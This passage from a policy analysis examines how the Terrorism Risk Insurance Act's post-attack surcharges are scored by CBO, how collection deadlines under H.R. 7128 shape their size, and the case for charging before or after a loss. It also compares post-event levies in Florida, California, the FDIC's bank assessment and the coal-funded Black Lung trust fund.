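| Surcharges collected | $2.0 billion | $4.6 billion | $6.6 billion |
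| Surcharges after lost taxes | $1.5 billion | $3.5 billion | $5.0 billion |

On these figures, the bill would add $5.1 billion to deficits over ten years. Most of that amount came from timing, because CBO assumed the Treasury would wait two years before imposing a surcharge and then take more than ten years to recover its money.

The rest came mainly from lost taxes. A surcharge raises businesses' costs, which reduces profits and wages and therefore income and payroll taxes. CBO normally assumed that such a charge would reduce other tax revenue by 25 cents for every dollar it raised.

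Budget rules called for Congress to offset the projected cost with higher revenue or spending cuts. Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, thought this made no sense because the government would spend nothing unless there was an attack. He called the projection "Sanskrit," according to PropertyCasualty360's *TRIA Cost Assessed by Budget Office* (2007), and House leaders did not address the issue when they brought their bill to the floor.

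A Senate amendment set collection deadlines and raised the required collection to 133 percent. If a quarter of each dollar is lost, the Treasury must collect about $1.33 to net $1. The Treasury's 2008 notice in the Federal Register links both changes to a letter of November 15, 2007, in which CBO estimated that the amendment would bring in enough revenue, early enough, to offset the bill's cost.

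A Senate bill from 2014 supports this explanation. It would have required the Treasury to collect 135.5 percent. By then CBO's estimate of lost taxes had risen to between 25.2 and 26.2 percent, depending on the year. Collecting 135.5 percent exactly offsets a loss of 26.2 percent. CBO concluded that the bill would have no net effect on the deficit over the full life of the federal payments.

The 140 percent that Congress enacted in 2015 fits less well, since it would match a tax loss of about 28.6 percent. The few extra points may have been a safety margin or part of a political bargain. CBO's working paper *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk in 2015 and Beyond* projected $3.1 billion of spending and about $3.5 billion of net revenue over ten years, so the renewed program appeared to reduce the deficit.

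Another possible explanation is that the extra money partly stands in for interest, which the law does not explicitly require the Treasury to recover. Unlike interest, though, the 40 percent does not depend on how long repayment takes.

Lost tax revenue would offset most of the extra 40 percent. In the earlier example of a single insurer, the Treasury paid $4 billion and had to collect $5.6 billion, an apparent gain of $1.6 billion. At a tax loss of 26.2 percent, the government as a whole would keep only about $4.1 billion of the $5.6 billion. With insurers bearing half the loss, the government would begin to lose money at about $59.6 billion of insured losses, just above the aggregate retention amount, rather than at the $68.5 billion given earlier. Policyholders would still pay the full surcharge, though most businesses could deduct it from their taxable income.

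### How the deadlines change the surcharge

The collection dates also fit the scoring explanation. They all fall on September 30, the last day of the federal fiscal year. The 2007 law set them in 2012 and 2017, the final years of the five-year and ten-year periods in CBO's estimate. Congress has since moved the dates later, and H.R. 7128 would do so again.

| | Collect in full by the first date | Collect 35% by the first date, the rest by the second | Collect in full by the second date | First and second dates (September 30) |
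|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 law | Attacks through 2010 | Attacks in 2011 | Attacks from 2012 | 2012 and 2017 |
| Current law | Attacks through 2022 | Attacks in 2023 | Attacks from 2024 | 2024 and 2029 |
| H.R. 7128 | Attacks through 2029 | Attacks in 2030 | Attacks from 2031 | 2031 and 2036 |

Because the dates are fixed, an attack later in a cycle leaves policyholders less time to repay. An attack on January 1, 2024 would have left 69 months for collection. An attack on December 31, 2027, the last day of the current program, would leave 21. To collect $41.1 billion in those 21 months, the Treasury would need a surcharge of about 7.4 percent of premiums, assuming premiums stayed at their 2024 level. A business with $100,000 a year in covered premiums would pay about $7,400 a year in surcharges.

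That calculation assumes that collection starts the day after the attack, which is impossible. If certification took three months and the loss estimate another three, the Treasury would have just enough time to give 180 days' notice before January 1, 2029. That would leave nine months to raise $41.1 billion before the deadline, which would require a surcharge of about 17 percent of premiums.

But the Treasury would probably not have to collect the whole amount by then. Its regulations apply each deadline only to money it has already paid out. The 2009 rule in the Federal Register gives the example of an attack for which the Treasury expects to pay $2 billion but has paid only $1 billion by the deadline. At the 133 percent rate then in force, the Treasury would have to collect $1.33 billion by that date and the rest afterwards.

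This matters a lot when claims settle slowly. If the Treasury had paid half of its share by September 2029, it would need to have collected about $20.5 billion, which would still take a surcharge of 8.6 percent of premiums over nine months. The 7.4 percent figure is therefore a fair guide to the surcharge's size, but the actual rate would depend heavily on how quickly insurers paid claims and how soon billing began.

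H.R. 7128 would allow more time to collect the surcharge after an attack in the next few years. The table below again uses $41.1 billion and assumes, for simplicity, that collection starts immediately.

| Date of attack | Current law | H.R. 7128 |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | 4.7% for 33 months | 2.7% for 57 months |
| December 31, 2027 | 7.4% for 21 months | 3.4% for 45 months |
| December 31, 2029 | program has ended | 7.4% for 21 months |
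| January 1, 2031 | program has ended | 2.2% for 69 months |
| December 31, 2034 | program has ended | 7.4% for 21 months |

The bill would move the periods of rapid repayment to 2029 and 2034 without removing them. A deadline a fixed number of years after each attack would avoid these periods, but some of the money would then arrive too late to count in the ten-year budget score. The House committee calls the new dates "technical amendments," but they would cut the surcharge for an attack at the end of 2027 by more than half.

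The Senate's bill, S. 4395, would also change the dates, according to the summary in Quiver's *S. 4395*. If the Senate followed the pattern of earlier renewals, the bill's deadlines would also be 2031 and 2036.

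## Collecting after a loss or charging before one: the case for each

Congress could avoid these surcharges by charging for the federal cover in advance, as a private reinsurer does. Critics of the Act have urged this for nearly two decades. Congress ordered a study of the idea in the 2015 renewal, but every renewal so far has left the cover free until an attack.

The groups that lobby for the program seldom directly defend collecting after a loss. When the House debated H.R. 7128 in June 2026, its sponsor, Representative Mike Flood, entered seven letters of support in the Congressional Record (2026). They came from insurance, real estate and mortgage groups, the Lloyd's of London insurance market and the US Chamber of Commerce. The groups argue that businesses need the backstop and that Congress should renew it early, but none of the letters mentions recoupment. Lloyd's and the Chamber would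 have preferred a renewal with no changes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Support for S. 4395, the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act* (2026), a letter to senators, also praises the program without discussing how the government would get its money back. Much of the case for collecting afterwards therefore comes from GAO's interviews for its 2017 study and from how the program works.

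### The case for collecting afterwards

The main argument for collecting after a loss is that nobody knows what to charge before one. Representative Emanuel Cleaver told the House that terrorism losses are "too large and too unpredictable for private insurers to price or absorb alone." Four industry associations, three insurers, a broker and a state regulator told GAO that no reliable model exists for man-made catastrophes of this kind. If the Treasury waits until after an attack, it can divide a known bill among policyholders without having to forecast losses.

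Critics can reply that insurers already charge for their own share of the same risk, but this is only weak evidence that anyone can price the federal share. Of the six insurers GAO interviewed, four charged more in densely populated areas, and some also considered a building's occupancy and how close it was to airports, subways or federal buildings. But GAO found that insurers mainly control terrorism risk by limiting how much they cover in one place, and treat price as secondary. The Act also caps their losses, which makes their share easier to price. The Treasury would have to price the losses above that cap, where the uncertainty is greatest.

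Another argument for collecting after a loss is that the money stays in use until someone needs it. An insurer's capital normally backs all its risks, so the same dollar can pay for a hurricane this year or a bombing in ten years. A terrorism fund would have sat untouched since 2002. It might also be diverted to other uses. The Congressional Budget Office raised a similar concern about letting insurers build up tax-free terrorism reserves, which they might use for other purposes if regulators did not watch closely.

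The small size of a federal premium weakens this argument. CBO's 2014 figures imply expected federal payments of about $555 million a year, or roughly a quarter of 1 percent of covered premiums in the late 2010s. At that rate, a business with $100,000 of covered premium would pay about $270 a year. A real premium would probably be higher to cover the risk of a very large loss, but even several times this amount would not tie up much capital.

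Free federal cover may also lead more businesses to insure. Holtz-Eakin (2005), then director of CBO, told senators that insurers could more easily offer catastrophe cover at low prices because they paid nothing for the federal reinsurance. About 60 percent of large businesses and property owners bought terrorism cover in 2013, up from less than 30 percent in 2003. Prices fell over that period, which CBO attributes partly to the program, but also to a growing supply of insurance and changing views of the risk.

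If insurers passed on a federal premium as part of the price of terrorism cover, a business could avoid it by dropping the cover. Some would, and after an attack they would probably ask for disaster aid. A business cannot avoid the post-event surcharge by dropping terrorism cover. An up-front charge on all covered policies would have the same advantage, but it would make businesses that declined terrorism cover pay for it every year.

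Finally, collecting afterwards spreads a ruinous loss across many businesses. In the earlier example, where a $6 billion loss fell on one insurer with $5 billion of annual covered premium, the Treasury would have to collect $5.6 billion from policyholders nationwide. Over two years, that is a surcharge of less than 0.9 percent, or about $880 a year for a business with $100,000 of covered premium. This is a strong argument for involving the government, but a fund built up in advance would also spread the loss. Collecting afterwards has a clear advantage only if the attack comes before the fund is large enough.

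### The case for charging first

The simplest objection to charging only after a loss is that the government is giving away something valuable. The Consumer Federation of America (2007) estimated that insurers had received a subsidy of about $6 billion since 2002. It wanted insurers to cover all losses below $100 billion themselves and to pay an actuarially sound premium for any remaining federal reinsurance. The group argued that if insurers had been paying premiums, the Treasury would have had money set aside for an attack, but it had none.

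The lack of a reserve fund is probably the least important part of this complaint. The Act already authorizes the Treasury to pay claims, and the government can borrow quickly. If a federal terrorism fund held Treasury securities, as federal trust funds usually do, the government would still have to find cash to redeem them after an attack. Charging in advance therefore mostly changes who pays and when.

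A more serious problem is that free cover keeps out private competitors. CBO notes that reinsurers have become more willing to take on terrorism risk but cannot compete with a government that charges insurers nothing. In 2014, most insurers could have lost 8 to 12 percent of their capital in a terrorist attack. They generally tried to keep that figure below 20 percent, so they had some room to take on more risk. *Insurers could underwrite more terrorism risk, CBO says*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes the same case and cites the view of the institute's analyst Ray Lehmann that private firms are "ready and able to do more."

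CBO partly agreed. In a paper written just after the program lapsed at the end of 2014, it expected most insurers to keep covering conventional attacks without federal help, but it did not expect private reinsurance to grow enough to replace the federal share. Businesses would have had fewer insurers to choose from, higher premiums and lower coverage limits, especially in high-risk areas. This suggests that a federal premium would bring in some private money, but probably not enough to make the backstop unnecessary.

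CBO's most fully developed economic argument is that TRIA weakens property owners' incentive to reduce their risk. Suppose the owner of a prominent office tower is considering whether to install vehicle barriers or move some staff out of a city center. Either step would reduce the expected loss from an attack, but part of that saving would go to the Treasury, and ultimately to policyholders across the country, who would have less to repay. The owner's premium would fall by less than the full saving, so the owner would have less reason to spend the money. A flat surcharge doesn't help, because everyone pays the same percentage however careful they have been.

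It is unclear how much this matters. CBO found little evidence about how the Act had affected safety spending, and thought ending the program might reduce losses only slightly. Businesses can hardly judge what a barrier is worth when they don't know how likely an attack is. An attacker may also just choose a different building if one is well guarded. Insurers still have some reason to care about safety, because they bear part of any loss.

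### Who subsidizes whom

The surcharge also moves money from low-risk businesses to high-risk ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that the federal cover has an expected cost of $30 a year for a rural warehouse and $3,000 a year for an office tower in Manhattan, and that each owner pays $100,000 a year for covered insurance. A risk-based charge would equal each building's expected cost, while a 4 percent surcharge after an attack would cost each owner $4,000 a year.

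Businesses without terrorism cover have the strongest complaint. About 78 percent of insured businesses bought the cover in 2017, according to Webel, so about 22 percent could have owed a surcharge for protection they had turned down. Some may have declined it because they thought their risk was negligible.

The best defense of this arrangement is that terrorists who attack prominent buildings are targeting the whole country. The Act covers only acts meant to coerce the public or the government, so it seems unfair to charge the whole cost to the places that happen to be hit. A big attack would also hurt businesses far away, and CBO thinks the program might help the economy stabilize sooner. But if the whole country is the target, this argument supports paying out of general taxation instead. It does not explain why the surcharge should apply to commercial property and liability policies but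 not to auto and malpractice policies.

Risk-based pricing can also be unfair. GAO judged possible federal charges by their efficiency, equity, ability to raise enough revenue, and administrative burden. An efficient charge would be higher for riskier businesses, while an equitable one might reflect what a business could afford. These goals can conflict, since a small shop beside a landmark may be both high-risk and short of money. GAO concluded that no single design would satisfy everyone.

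### What CBO expects the program to cost

The claim that taxpayers subsidize the program is harder to support, at least on average, because CBO's probability-weighted estimates have moved from a net cost to a net saving.

| Estimate | Federal spending | Net revenue | Effect on the deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 renewal for seven years, all years | $7.7 billion | about $6.7 billion | increases by about $1 billion |
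| 2014 bill for six years, first ten years | $3.0 billion | $3.5 billion | falls by $450 million |
| 2014 bill for six years, all years | $3.3 billion | $3.5 billion | falls by about $120 million |
| 2026 House bill for seven years | several billion dollars | several billion dollars | falls by more than $1 billion |

The last row is the current estimate, which Flood entered in the Congressional Record before the House vote. The older rows are useful mainly because CBO explained the basis for them.

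The saving projected in 2014 depended on two recoupment rules. If Congress had required the Treasury to collect 100 percent of the mandatory amount instead of 140 percent, the bill would have cost about $900 million. If Congress had kept the 140 percent but given the Treasury ten years after an attack to collect it, the ten-year estimate would have been about $1 billion worse, though the cost over all years would have been roughly the same.

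Beider and Torregrosa (2020), in *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risk and Its Effects on the Budget*, explain CBO's methods and reach a similar conclusion about the program as renewed in 2019. They expect a net saving because surcharges would more than repay the Treasury unless the attack was exceptionally large. They add that the government still bears the risk of a catastrophic loss and could lose money if policymakers changed the surcharge after an attack.

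An average also leaves out the price of bearing risk. Private investors would want to be paid for promising up to $80 billion after a disaster, even if they expected to break even over many years. Taxpayers receive no such payment, so they provide a subsidy, mostly by taking on the risk of the very largest attacks. For smaller attacks, other policyholders provide most of the subsidy.

One common defense of the program is therefore only partly right. A coalition of insurers, brokers and real estate groups told Flood in a June 2026 letter that the Act makes cover available at virtually no cost to taxpayers. That has been true so far because there has been no certified attack. It would remain true after most attacks only if the Treasury collected what the law requires.

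### The alternatives GAO examined

The idea of charging insurers before a loss had some support in Congress in 2014. CBO's *S. 2244 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2014* (2014) notes that the Senate committee's bill called for a GAO study of the effects of collecting premiums. The law that Congress passed in January 2015 called for a broader review of ways to fund the program. GAO published that review two years later, and it covered two kinds of federal charge and several ways for insurers to set money aside.

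| Option | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Premium-like charge | Insurers or policyholders pay in advance towards the federal share of losses. It could replace recoupment. | Hard to price, and could fall short if an attack came early |
| Backstop charge | Insurers or policyholders pay a fee for the government's promise. Recoupment could stay in place to cover actual losses. | The fee is not meant to cover the losses |
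| Reserves for future attacks | Insurers record a liability for terrorism losses that have not happened yet. | Conflicts with current accounting and tax rules |
| Extra capital | Regulators require insurers to hold more capital for terrorism risk. | Current state capital formulas do not address terrorism specifically |
| Separate assets | Insurers hold assets that they can use only for terrorism losses. | Leaves less money available for other risks |

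The premium-like charge most resembles ordinary insurance. Congress could vary it by risk, or set a flat rate, which would be easier to run but would do less to encourage safety. GAO considered basing the charge on what insurers already charge for terrorism coverage. That would be simple, but it would carry over the inaccuracies in those prices.

A useful fund would also take a long time to build. A 2026 attack that caused losses equal to the aggregate retention amount would cost the Treasury about $29.3 billion if insurers bore half. At $555 million a year, the fund would take more than 50 years to reach that sum, not counting interest. The Treasury would have to borrow for any large attack before then, and would probably need a surcharge or some other tax to repay the loan. Congress could charge more to fill the fund sooner, but businesses would then pay well above the expected cost.

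A backstop charge avoids this difficulty because it doesn't have to match expected losses, so a government can set one without settling what the cover is worth. For example, Britain's terrorism insurance program pays the British government a percentage of the premiums it collects from insurers, and CBO reported that this share had recently risen from 10 percent to 50 percent. At those two rates, the US government would have collected $6.4 billion or $32 billion of the $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums that insurers earned from 2003 through 2025. These estimates assume that a charge would not have changed prices or the number of buyers, though it almost certainly would have.

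Australia's program buys private reinsurance for part of the government's exposure, and the price gives some indication of the value of the rest. CBO suggested that the US government could do the same. The price would come from reinsurers with their own money at stake, though they might not quote one for the largest losses.

With set-asides, insurers would instead keep the money and could use it to cover their own share of losses or some of the federal share too. Accounting standards let insurers create a loss reserve only for an event that has already happened, and federal tax law allows deductions on the same basis. Congress could change the tax treatment, but state regulators and accounting bodies would also have to act. GAO found examples of set-asides in six other countries, so these obstacles can be overcome.

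GAO estimated the effects using insurance data, loss scenarios and assumptions about how buyers respond to prices. It called the results illustrative, and it interviewed too few insurers to represent the industry. It concluded that the current system and some of the alternatives could raise prices and affect how many businesses buy terrorism cover. Setting aside separate assets could make it harder for insurers to manage their other risks. The government would remain exposed to losses under every option. GAO found that Congress could soften the effects by allowing more time for recoupment, charging a broad group of policyholders, or giving insurers some flexibility over the assets they set aside.

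The most practical alternative is probably to charge a modest amount for the backstop and keep recoupment. This would end free federal cover and bring in some money every year without depending on an accurate forecast. It would do little for safety, however, unless riskier businesses paid more.

### The Rose amendment

Representative John Rose, a Tennessee Republican, tried to reopen the question on January 22, 2026, when the House Financial Services Committee considered H.R. 7128. His amendment failed 2 to 49, and the committee then approved the bill 51 to 2.

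Rose set out his reasons in dissenting views attached to the House Financial Services Committee's report. The amendment would have cut the federal share of losses to 75 percent, then by one percentage point a year until it reached 70 percent. It would have raised the program trigger by $10 million a year to $250 million, and then with inflation. It would have ended the program five years after the bill became law.

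It would also have ordered the Treasury to study an annual participation fee for insurers, with larger insurers paying more. The money would go into a fund that the government could use only for the program's future costs. The Treasury would also have considered whether small insurers could opt out of having to offer terrorism cover.

Rose argued that Congress had promised a temporary program and that the market no longer needed it. He objected that insurers had collected about $56.7 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2023 while taxpayers provided "free reinsurance."

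The point about a broken promise is fair, since the statute does describe the program as temporary, but the point about premiums is weaker. Insurers told GAO that they charge for their own deductibles and co-payments but not for the federal share, and most of those GAO interviewed spent part of the money on private reinsurance. Rose's dissent also never mentions recoupment. Policyholders would repay the Treasury in full after most attacks, so taxpayers would bear much less of the cost than he implies. His complaint applies mainly to losses above the aggregate retention amount, which a participation fee would also take longest to cover.

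Hermann reads the vote as a sign that reducing taxpayers' exposure is not a priority in the House. That seems right, but the vote is weaker evidence of what members think of the fee itself. The amendment combined a study with three immediate changes to a program that most members wanted to renew quickly, and a member who liked the study could easily have voted against the package. There was no sign of major opposition in the Senate either, where the Banking Committee approved S. 4395 by 24 votes to none in September, according to Hemenway.

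### Where the two sides disagree about the facts

Part of this dispute is about fairness, which evidence won't settle. But both sides also rely on factual claims about pricing, economic recovery and the government's willingness to collect.

Insurers pricing terrorism coverage can estimate reasonably well how bad an attack would be, but its likelihood is much harder to estimate. As an example of severity estimates, one insurer told GAO that it calculates the loss from a building collapse at more than 200 landmarks. Modeling firms assign probabilities to different attacks, and the body that sets workers' compensation rates in 38 states uses them, but it has little real experience to check them against.

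CBO's estimates show how uncertain the price is. Its 2007 estimate implied federal payments of $1.1 billion a year, about twice what its 2014 estimate implied. Part of the drop came from making insurers pay more, but CBO had also lowered its estimate of expected losses, in line with some commercial modelers. A premium based on the first estimate might have been far too high, or one based on the second might be too low, and there is no good way to tell which. Supporters of later collection are therefore right that the government could not set an accurate premium, but Britain's example shows that it could still set a usable one.

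The second disagreement is about whether surcharges would slow the recovery from an attack. The Treasury would pay insurers before it collected anything from policyholders, which would help the recovery. The total would also be small relative to the economy, since even the $41.1 billion collection in the earlier example is less than 0.2 percent of one year's US output.

A surcharge could still hurt some businesses badly. Insurers would probably be raising their prices at the same time, and firms in the damaged city would pay the surcharge too. GAO found that an attack in 2017, when the law allowed the least time for collection, could have led to large surcharges. An up-front premium would take smaller amounts in normal years, which should be easier to bear. No one has measured either effect, but the harm from a surcharge probably depends more on the collection deadlines than on the decision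 to collect afterwards.

The government might not collect the surcharges after a loss. The Secretary may waive the optional part, and Congress could reduce or postpone the mandatory part with a new law. CBO warned that after a very large attack, policymakers might hesitate to tax every commercial policyholder, including those without terrorism cover, especially if the economy was weak. An up-front premium avoids this risk because the government would already have the money.

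The House bill could increase the temptation. The version that passed the House relaxes the committee's 90-day limit on certification, allowing an extension to as much as a year after the attack. The Treasury requested the change, according to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities. If an attack occurred on December 31, 2029, certification could come as late as the end of 2030. Another 90 days for the loss estimate and the 180 days' notice that the Treasury prefers would run until late September 2031. The deadline for recovering whatever the Treasury had paid by then would be September 30. The Treasury would have to shorten the notice and impose a very high surcharge, or Congress would have to move the deadline.

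Congress has already moved these dates several times, but never when there were losses to recoup. The Treasury has never had to impose a surcharge, so the best evidence on whether governments follow through on collecting comes from levies imposed after other kinds of loss.

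## Post-event levies that have been collected, and one that fell short

Governments have charged insurance customers, insurers, banks and coal companies for large losses that had already happened. Florida policyholders and big US banks paid roughly what officials asked, and California's insurers have faced a smaller levy. A federal tax on coal has done much worse, and the fund it supports is still borrowing from the US Treasury nearly 50 years after the tax began.

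### Florida's hurricane levy

Florida's levy is the closest match to the Act's surcharge. After Hurricane Andrew struck the state in 1992 and at least 11 insurers failed, the legislature created the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, which reimburses home insurers for part of their losses from very large hurricanes. The fund's *2025 Annual Report* describes how it raises money. Insurers pay the fund a premium every year, whereas the US Treasury charges no premium for terrorism cover. If a bad season uses up the fund's cash, it sells bonds and repays them with an "emergency assessment," a percentage added to most property and casualty premiums in the state.

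The hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 cost the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund $9.40 billion, according to its *Combined Financial Statements* for 2014 and 2015. Hurricane Wilma, in October 2005, accounted for well over half of that. To pay for the 2005 losses, the fund sold $1.35 billion of bonds in 2006, $625 million in 2008 and $676 million in 2010. These bonds total $2.65 billion, so policyholders paid for a little over a quarter of the cost afterwards. The fund's existing money and continuing premiums covered the rest.

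The assessment was 1 percent of premium on policies that began or renewed from January 2007, about 14 months after Wilma. It rose to 1.3 percent in 2011 and ended for policies starting in 2015. It applied to car insurance but not to workers' compensation or medical malpractice. In the year to June 2014 it raised $499 million, which implies a base of about $38 billion in premiums. PropertyCasualty360 (2010) put the cost at about $60 a year per policyholder, with the 2011 increase adding another $18.

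The main difficulty was estimating the losses. The fund first underestimated them and was still borrowing for Wilma nearly five years after the storm. It then overestimated them, and cut its estimates by $178.5 million in 2013 and $186 million in 2014. In July 2014 it set aside enough money to pay off the last bonds early, at a cost of $34.7 million. FlaglerLive (2014) reported that the governor and cabinet had just decided to end the assessment 18 months early.

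Florida homeowners paid a second levy for the same storms. Citizens, the state-created insurer for people who cannot find private cover, had a $1.7 billion shortfall. According to Insurance Journal (2015), Citizens charged property policyholders 1.4 percent from 2007 and 1 percent from 2011, and stopped in mid-2015, two years ahead of schedule. At their highest, the two levies together came to 2.4 percent of a homeowner's premium.

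Florida was also lucky that the fund never had to raise money for a new disaster while policyholders were repaying the old one. The fund's list of past losses shows no payments for any hurricane between Wilma in 2005 and Irma in 2017. Even so, repayment took so long that people who moved to the state in 2013 helped pay for storms that struck before they arrived. This delay is the main criticism in the R Street Institute's *A decade after Charley, Florida’s still paying the bill*.

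Florida's levy worked, but the state still chose to collect more money before losses occurred. In 2009, two years into the assessment, the legislature ordered the fund to charge higher premiums so that it would depend less on borrowing. The increase has been 25 percent since 2013. The fund's balance reached $15.0 billion in the 2017 season, about twice what Irma cost it.

At the end of 2025 the fund had a balance of $9.66 billion. It owed $3.25 billion on bonds sold in advance to have cash ready for a storm, and nothing on bonds sold after one. It can charge up to 6 percent of premium for one year's storms and 10 percent for several years' storms combined. On the current premium base of $92.12 billion, those rates would raise about $5.5 billion and $9.2 billion a year. But the state does not guarantee the fund's debts, and the fund expects to be able to borrow only about $7.1 billion in the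 first year after a hurricane, so even a large levy can be slow to produce cash. The Act avoids this problem because the Treasury can borrow far more cheaply than any state fund.

### California's levy on insurers

In California, insurers paid first and could then ask to bill their customers for half. The California FAIR Plan is a pool of private insurers that covers property owners who cannot buy ordinary insurance. After the Palisades and Eaton fires of January 2025, the plan estimated its losses at about $4 billion. It had some reinsurance and roughly $1.2 billion in cash, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California homeowners will pay part of FAIR Plan’s $1 billion assessment*.

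On February 11, California's insurance commissioner, Ricardo Lara, approved a $1 billion levy on the insurers. By then the FAIR Plan had paid more than $914 million, according to Insurance Journal's *California Approves FAIR Plan Request to Assess Insurers $1B for Wildfire Claims* (2025). Less than six months earlier, Lara had told the industry that future levies were "highly unlikely," according to Axios' *California homeowners will share pain of LA fire losses* (2025).

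Until 2025 the insurers would have borne the whole amount. According to LAist, Lara had changed the rules as part of an effort to make property insurance easier to find in the state. Insurers can now recover from their customers half of the first $1 billion of a levy and everything above that. The law firm Faegre Drinker says the regulator must approve each insurer's charge in advance, and the charge must be temporary and separate from the premium. Insurers also face restrictions on billing customers for any part of the levy that their own reinsurance covers.

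Customers would therefore pay at most $500 million, or about $60 for each of the 8.3 million privately insured households in the state. The actual total is probably lower, because only some insurers applied. Each insurer sets its own fee. The California Department of Insurance's *FAQ* on changing the fees shows that collection ran into a second year.

Many of the insurers were already paying their own customers' claims from the same fires when they were charged this levy. A larger levy might have led some to leave the state, leaving fewer insurers to pay the next one. Passing half of the cost to customers reduces that risk, because most homeowners with a mortgage cannot go without insurance, but it also means that people who never bought a FAIR Plan policy pay for its losses.

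The levy has not made the plan secure. Even after receiving the $1 billion, the plan expected to have just under $400 million in cash by July 2025. In the mid-1990s, legislators tried to make such levies less likely by requiring the plan to charge enough to cover its expected losses, according to a California Senate paper. But premiums that cover average losses can still fall far short in a year with two very destructive fires.

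### Surviving banks pay for failed ones

Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) normally guarantees deposits only up to a limit, so larger depositors can lose money. The government feared that panic would spread, so the Treasury Secretary invoked an exception that let the FDIC protect all depositors. The law required the FDIC to recover the cost of using this exception from the banking industry.

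According to the FDIC's *Special Assessment Collection* (2025), each bank pays a percentage of the uninsured deposits it held on December 31, 2022, excluding the first $5 billion. The rate was 3.36 basis points (0.0336%) a quarter. A bank with $105 billion of uninsured deposits would therefore be charged on $100 billion and pay $33.6 million a quarter.

Only 114 banking organizations owed anything, in a system of nearly 4,400 insured banks. No bank with less than $5 billion in total assets paid. The FDIC wanted to charge the banks that had benefited most from the rescue, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC issues final special assessment to recover Deposit Insurance Fund losses* (2023). That is reasonable, since banks with many large, uninsured depositors had the most to fear from a run.

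The bill depended on deposits from before the failures, so a bank could not reduce it by shrinking or turning away large customers. Under the Act, by contrast, a business can lower its surcharge by buying less insurance. Mergers have cut the number of banks paying to 110, but collections still averaged $2.1 billion a quarter.

The first payments were due in June 2024, 15 months after the failures. The FDIC spread the payments over eight quarters, partly to avoid draining cash from banks. It had collected $12.7 billion by the end of September 2025 and expected the last payment, due on March 30, 2026, to bring the total to $16.7 billion, which was then its estimate of the loss.

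As in Florida, officials had trouble working out what the payers owed. In March 2024 the FDIC expected to need $19.2 billion, but the estimate later fell. The original rule would have made the banks pay about $250 million too much, so the FDIC cut the final quarter's rate to 2.97 basis points. The loss estimate assumes that Silicon Valley Bank's former parent company will win its lawsuit claiming that the FDIC owes it $1.71 billion for a deposit. If the company loses, the banks will have overpaid by up to that amount and will get credits against their regular deposit insurance premiums. If the final loss is higher than expected, the banks will have to pay once more, at 45 days' notice.

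The American Bankers Association asked the FDIC to delay collection while the case continued, according to *ABA urges FDIC to pause special assessment collection* (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). Tabitha Edgens of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, called the 2023 rule flawed but supported the correction. These objections were mild for a bill of nearly $17 billion, probably in part because banks already paid the FDIC every quarter and could see that the law required the FDIC to recover the money.

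Congress put a more ambitious version of this idea into the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, for large financial companies whose failure would threaten the whole system. The Orderly Liquidation Fund holds no money in advance. The FDIC would take over the failed company and borrow from the Treasury, up to 10 percent of the company's total assets in the first 30 days and later up to 90 percent of the value of the assets available for repayment. It would repay the loan by selling those assets. If the sales did not clear the debt within five years, the FDIC would have to charge the rest first to creditors who had received more than they would have in an ordinary liquidation, and then to large bank holding companies and other large financial firms. Regulators have never used the fund, so nobody has tested whether those firms could pay. A crisis that ruined one giant firm would probably weaken the others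 too.

### A coal tax and a shrinking industry

Black lung is an incurable disease that miners develop by breathing coal dust, usually over many years. Under federal law, the company that last employed a disabled miner generally owes him benefits. The Black Lung Disability Trust Fund pays if that company no longer exists or does not pay. A miner with no dependents receives about $9,500 a year plus medical care, according to GAO's *Black Lung Benefits Program* (2026). Congress meant the fund as a fallback, but in fiscal year 2025 it supported 8,939 beneficiaries, while mining companies supported 6,767.

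A tax on coal sold in the United States pays for the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund. Szymendera, Sherlock and Cilluffo (2023) trace the tax's history in *The Black Lung Program, the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund*, a Congressional Research Service report. Congress wanted the coal industry, rather than taxpayers, to bear the cost of black lung disease. In 1978 it set the tax at 50 cents a ton for coal from underground mines and 25 cents for coal from surface mines. It doubled the rates in 1982 and raised them in 1986 to $1.10 and 55 cents, with a maximum of 4.4 percent of the sale price. Those rates still apply, but inflation has since removed roughly two-thirds of their value.

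The fund's financial trouble began before the decline of coal, which is the usual explanation for its debt. Benefits and administrative costs exceeded revenue throughout the 1980s. The fund borrowed the difference from the Treasury and had to pay interest on it, except during a five-year break that Congress granted that decade. By 2008 it owed more than $10 billion. Congress forgave part of the debt and refinanced the rest, expecting the fund to clear it by 2040.

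The revenue that plan depended on never came, because power plants switched to cheaper natural gas and then to renewables, and domestic coal production fell. Congress also let the tax drop to its 1978 rates for all of 2019 and for nine months of 2022, before making the higher rates permanent. In 2023 Szymendera and colleagues expected the permanent rates to bring in slightly more than the fund would spend on benefits and running costs through 2025, but not enough to repay its debts.

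Even that modest forecast no longer seems to hold. The Department of Labor's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* projects that receipts in fiscal 2027 will cover the fund's administrative costs, 44 percent of its benefits and none of its interest. The fund is projected to owe $291 million in interest that year, about two and a half times the $115 million it will pay in benefits. It will need to borrow $4.24 billion, mostly to repay $3.8 billion of earlier short-term loans. Its total debt was $4.6 billion at the end of fiscal 2021. The total is probably higher now, since the new borrowing alone nearly matches that figure and excludes the bonds left over from the 2008 refinancing.

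Bankruptcies have added to the fund's costs. The government lets some mining companies insure themselves if they post security, such as a bond that would pay benefits if the company failed, but the security was often far too small. GAO reported in 2020 that bankruptcies from 2014 through 2016 had moved an estimated $865 million of liabilities to the fund. GAO had earlier estimated the transfers since 2014 at just over $310 million. The Appalachian Citizens' Law Center (2025), which represents miners, says that self-insured companies owed more than $600 million and had posted only $120 million in security.

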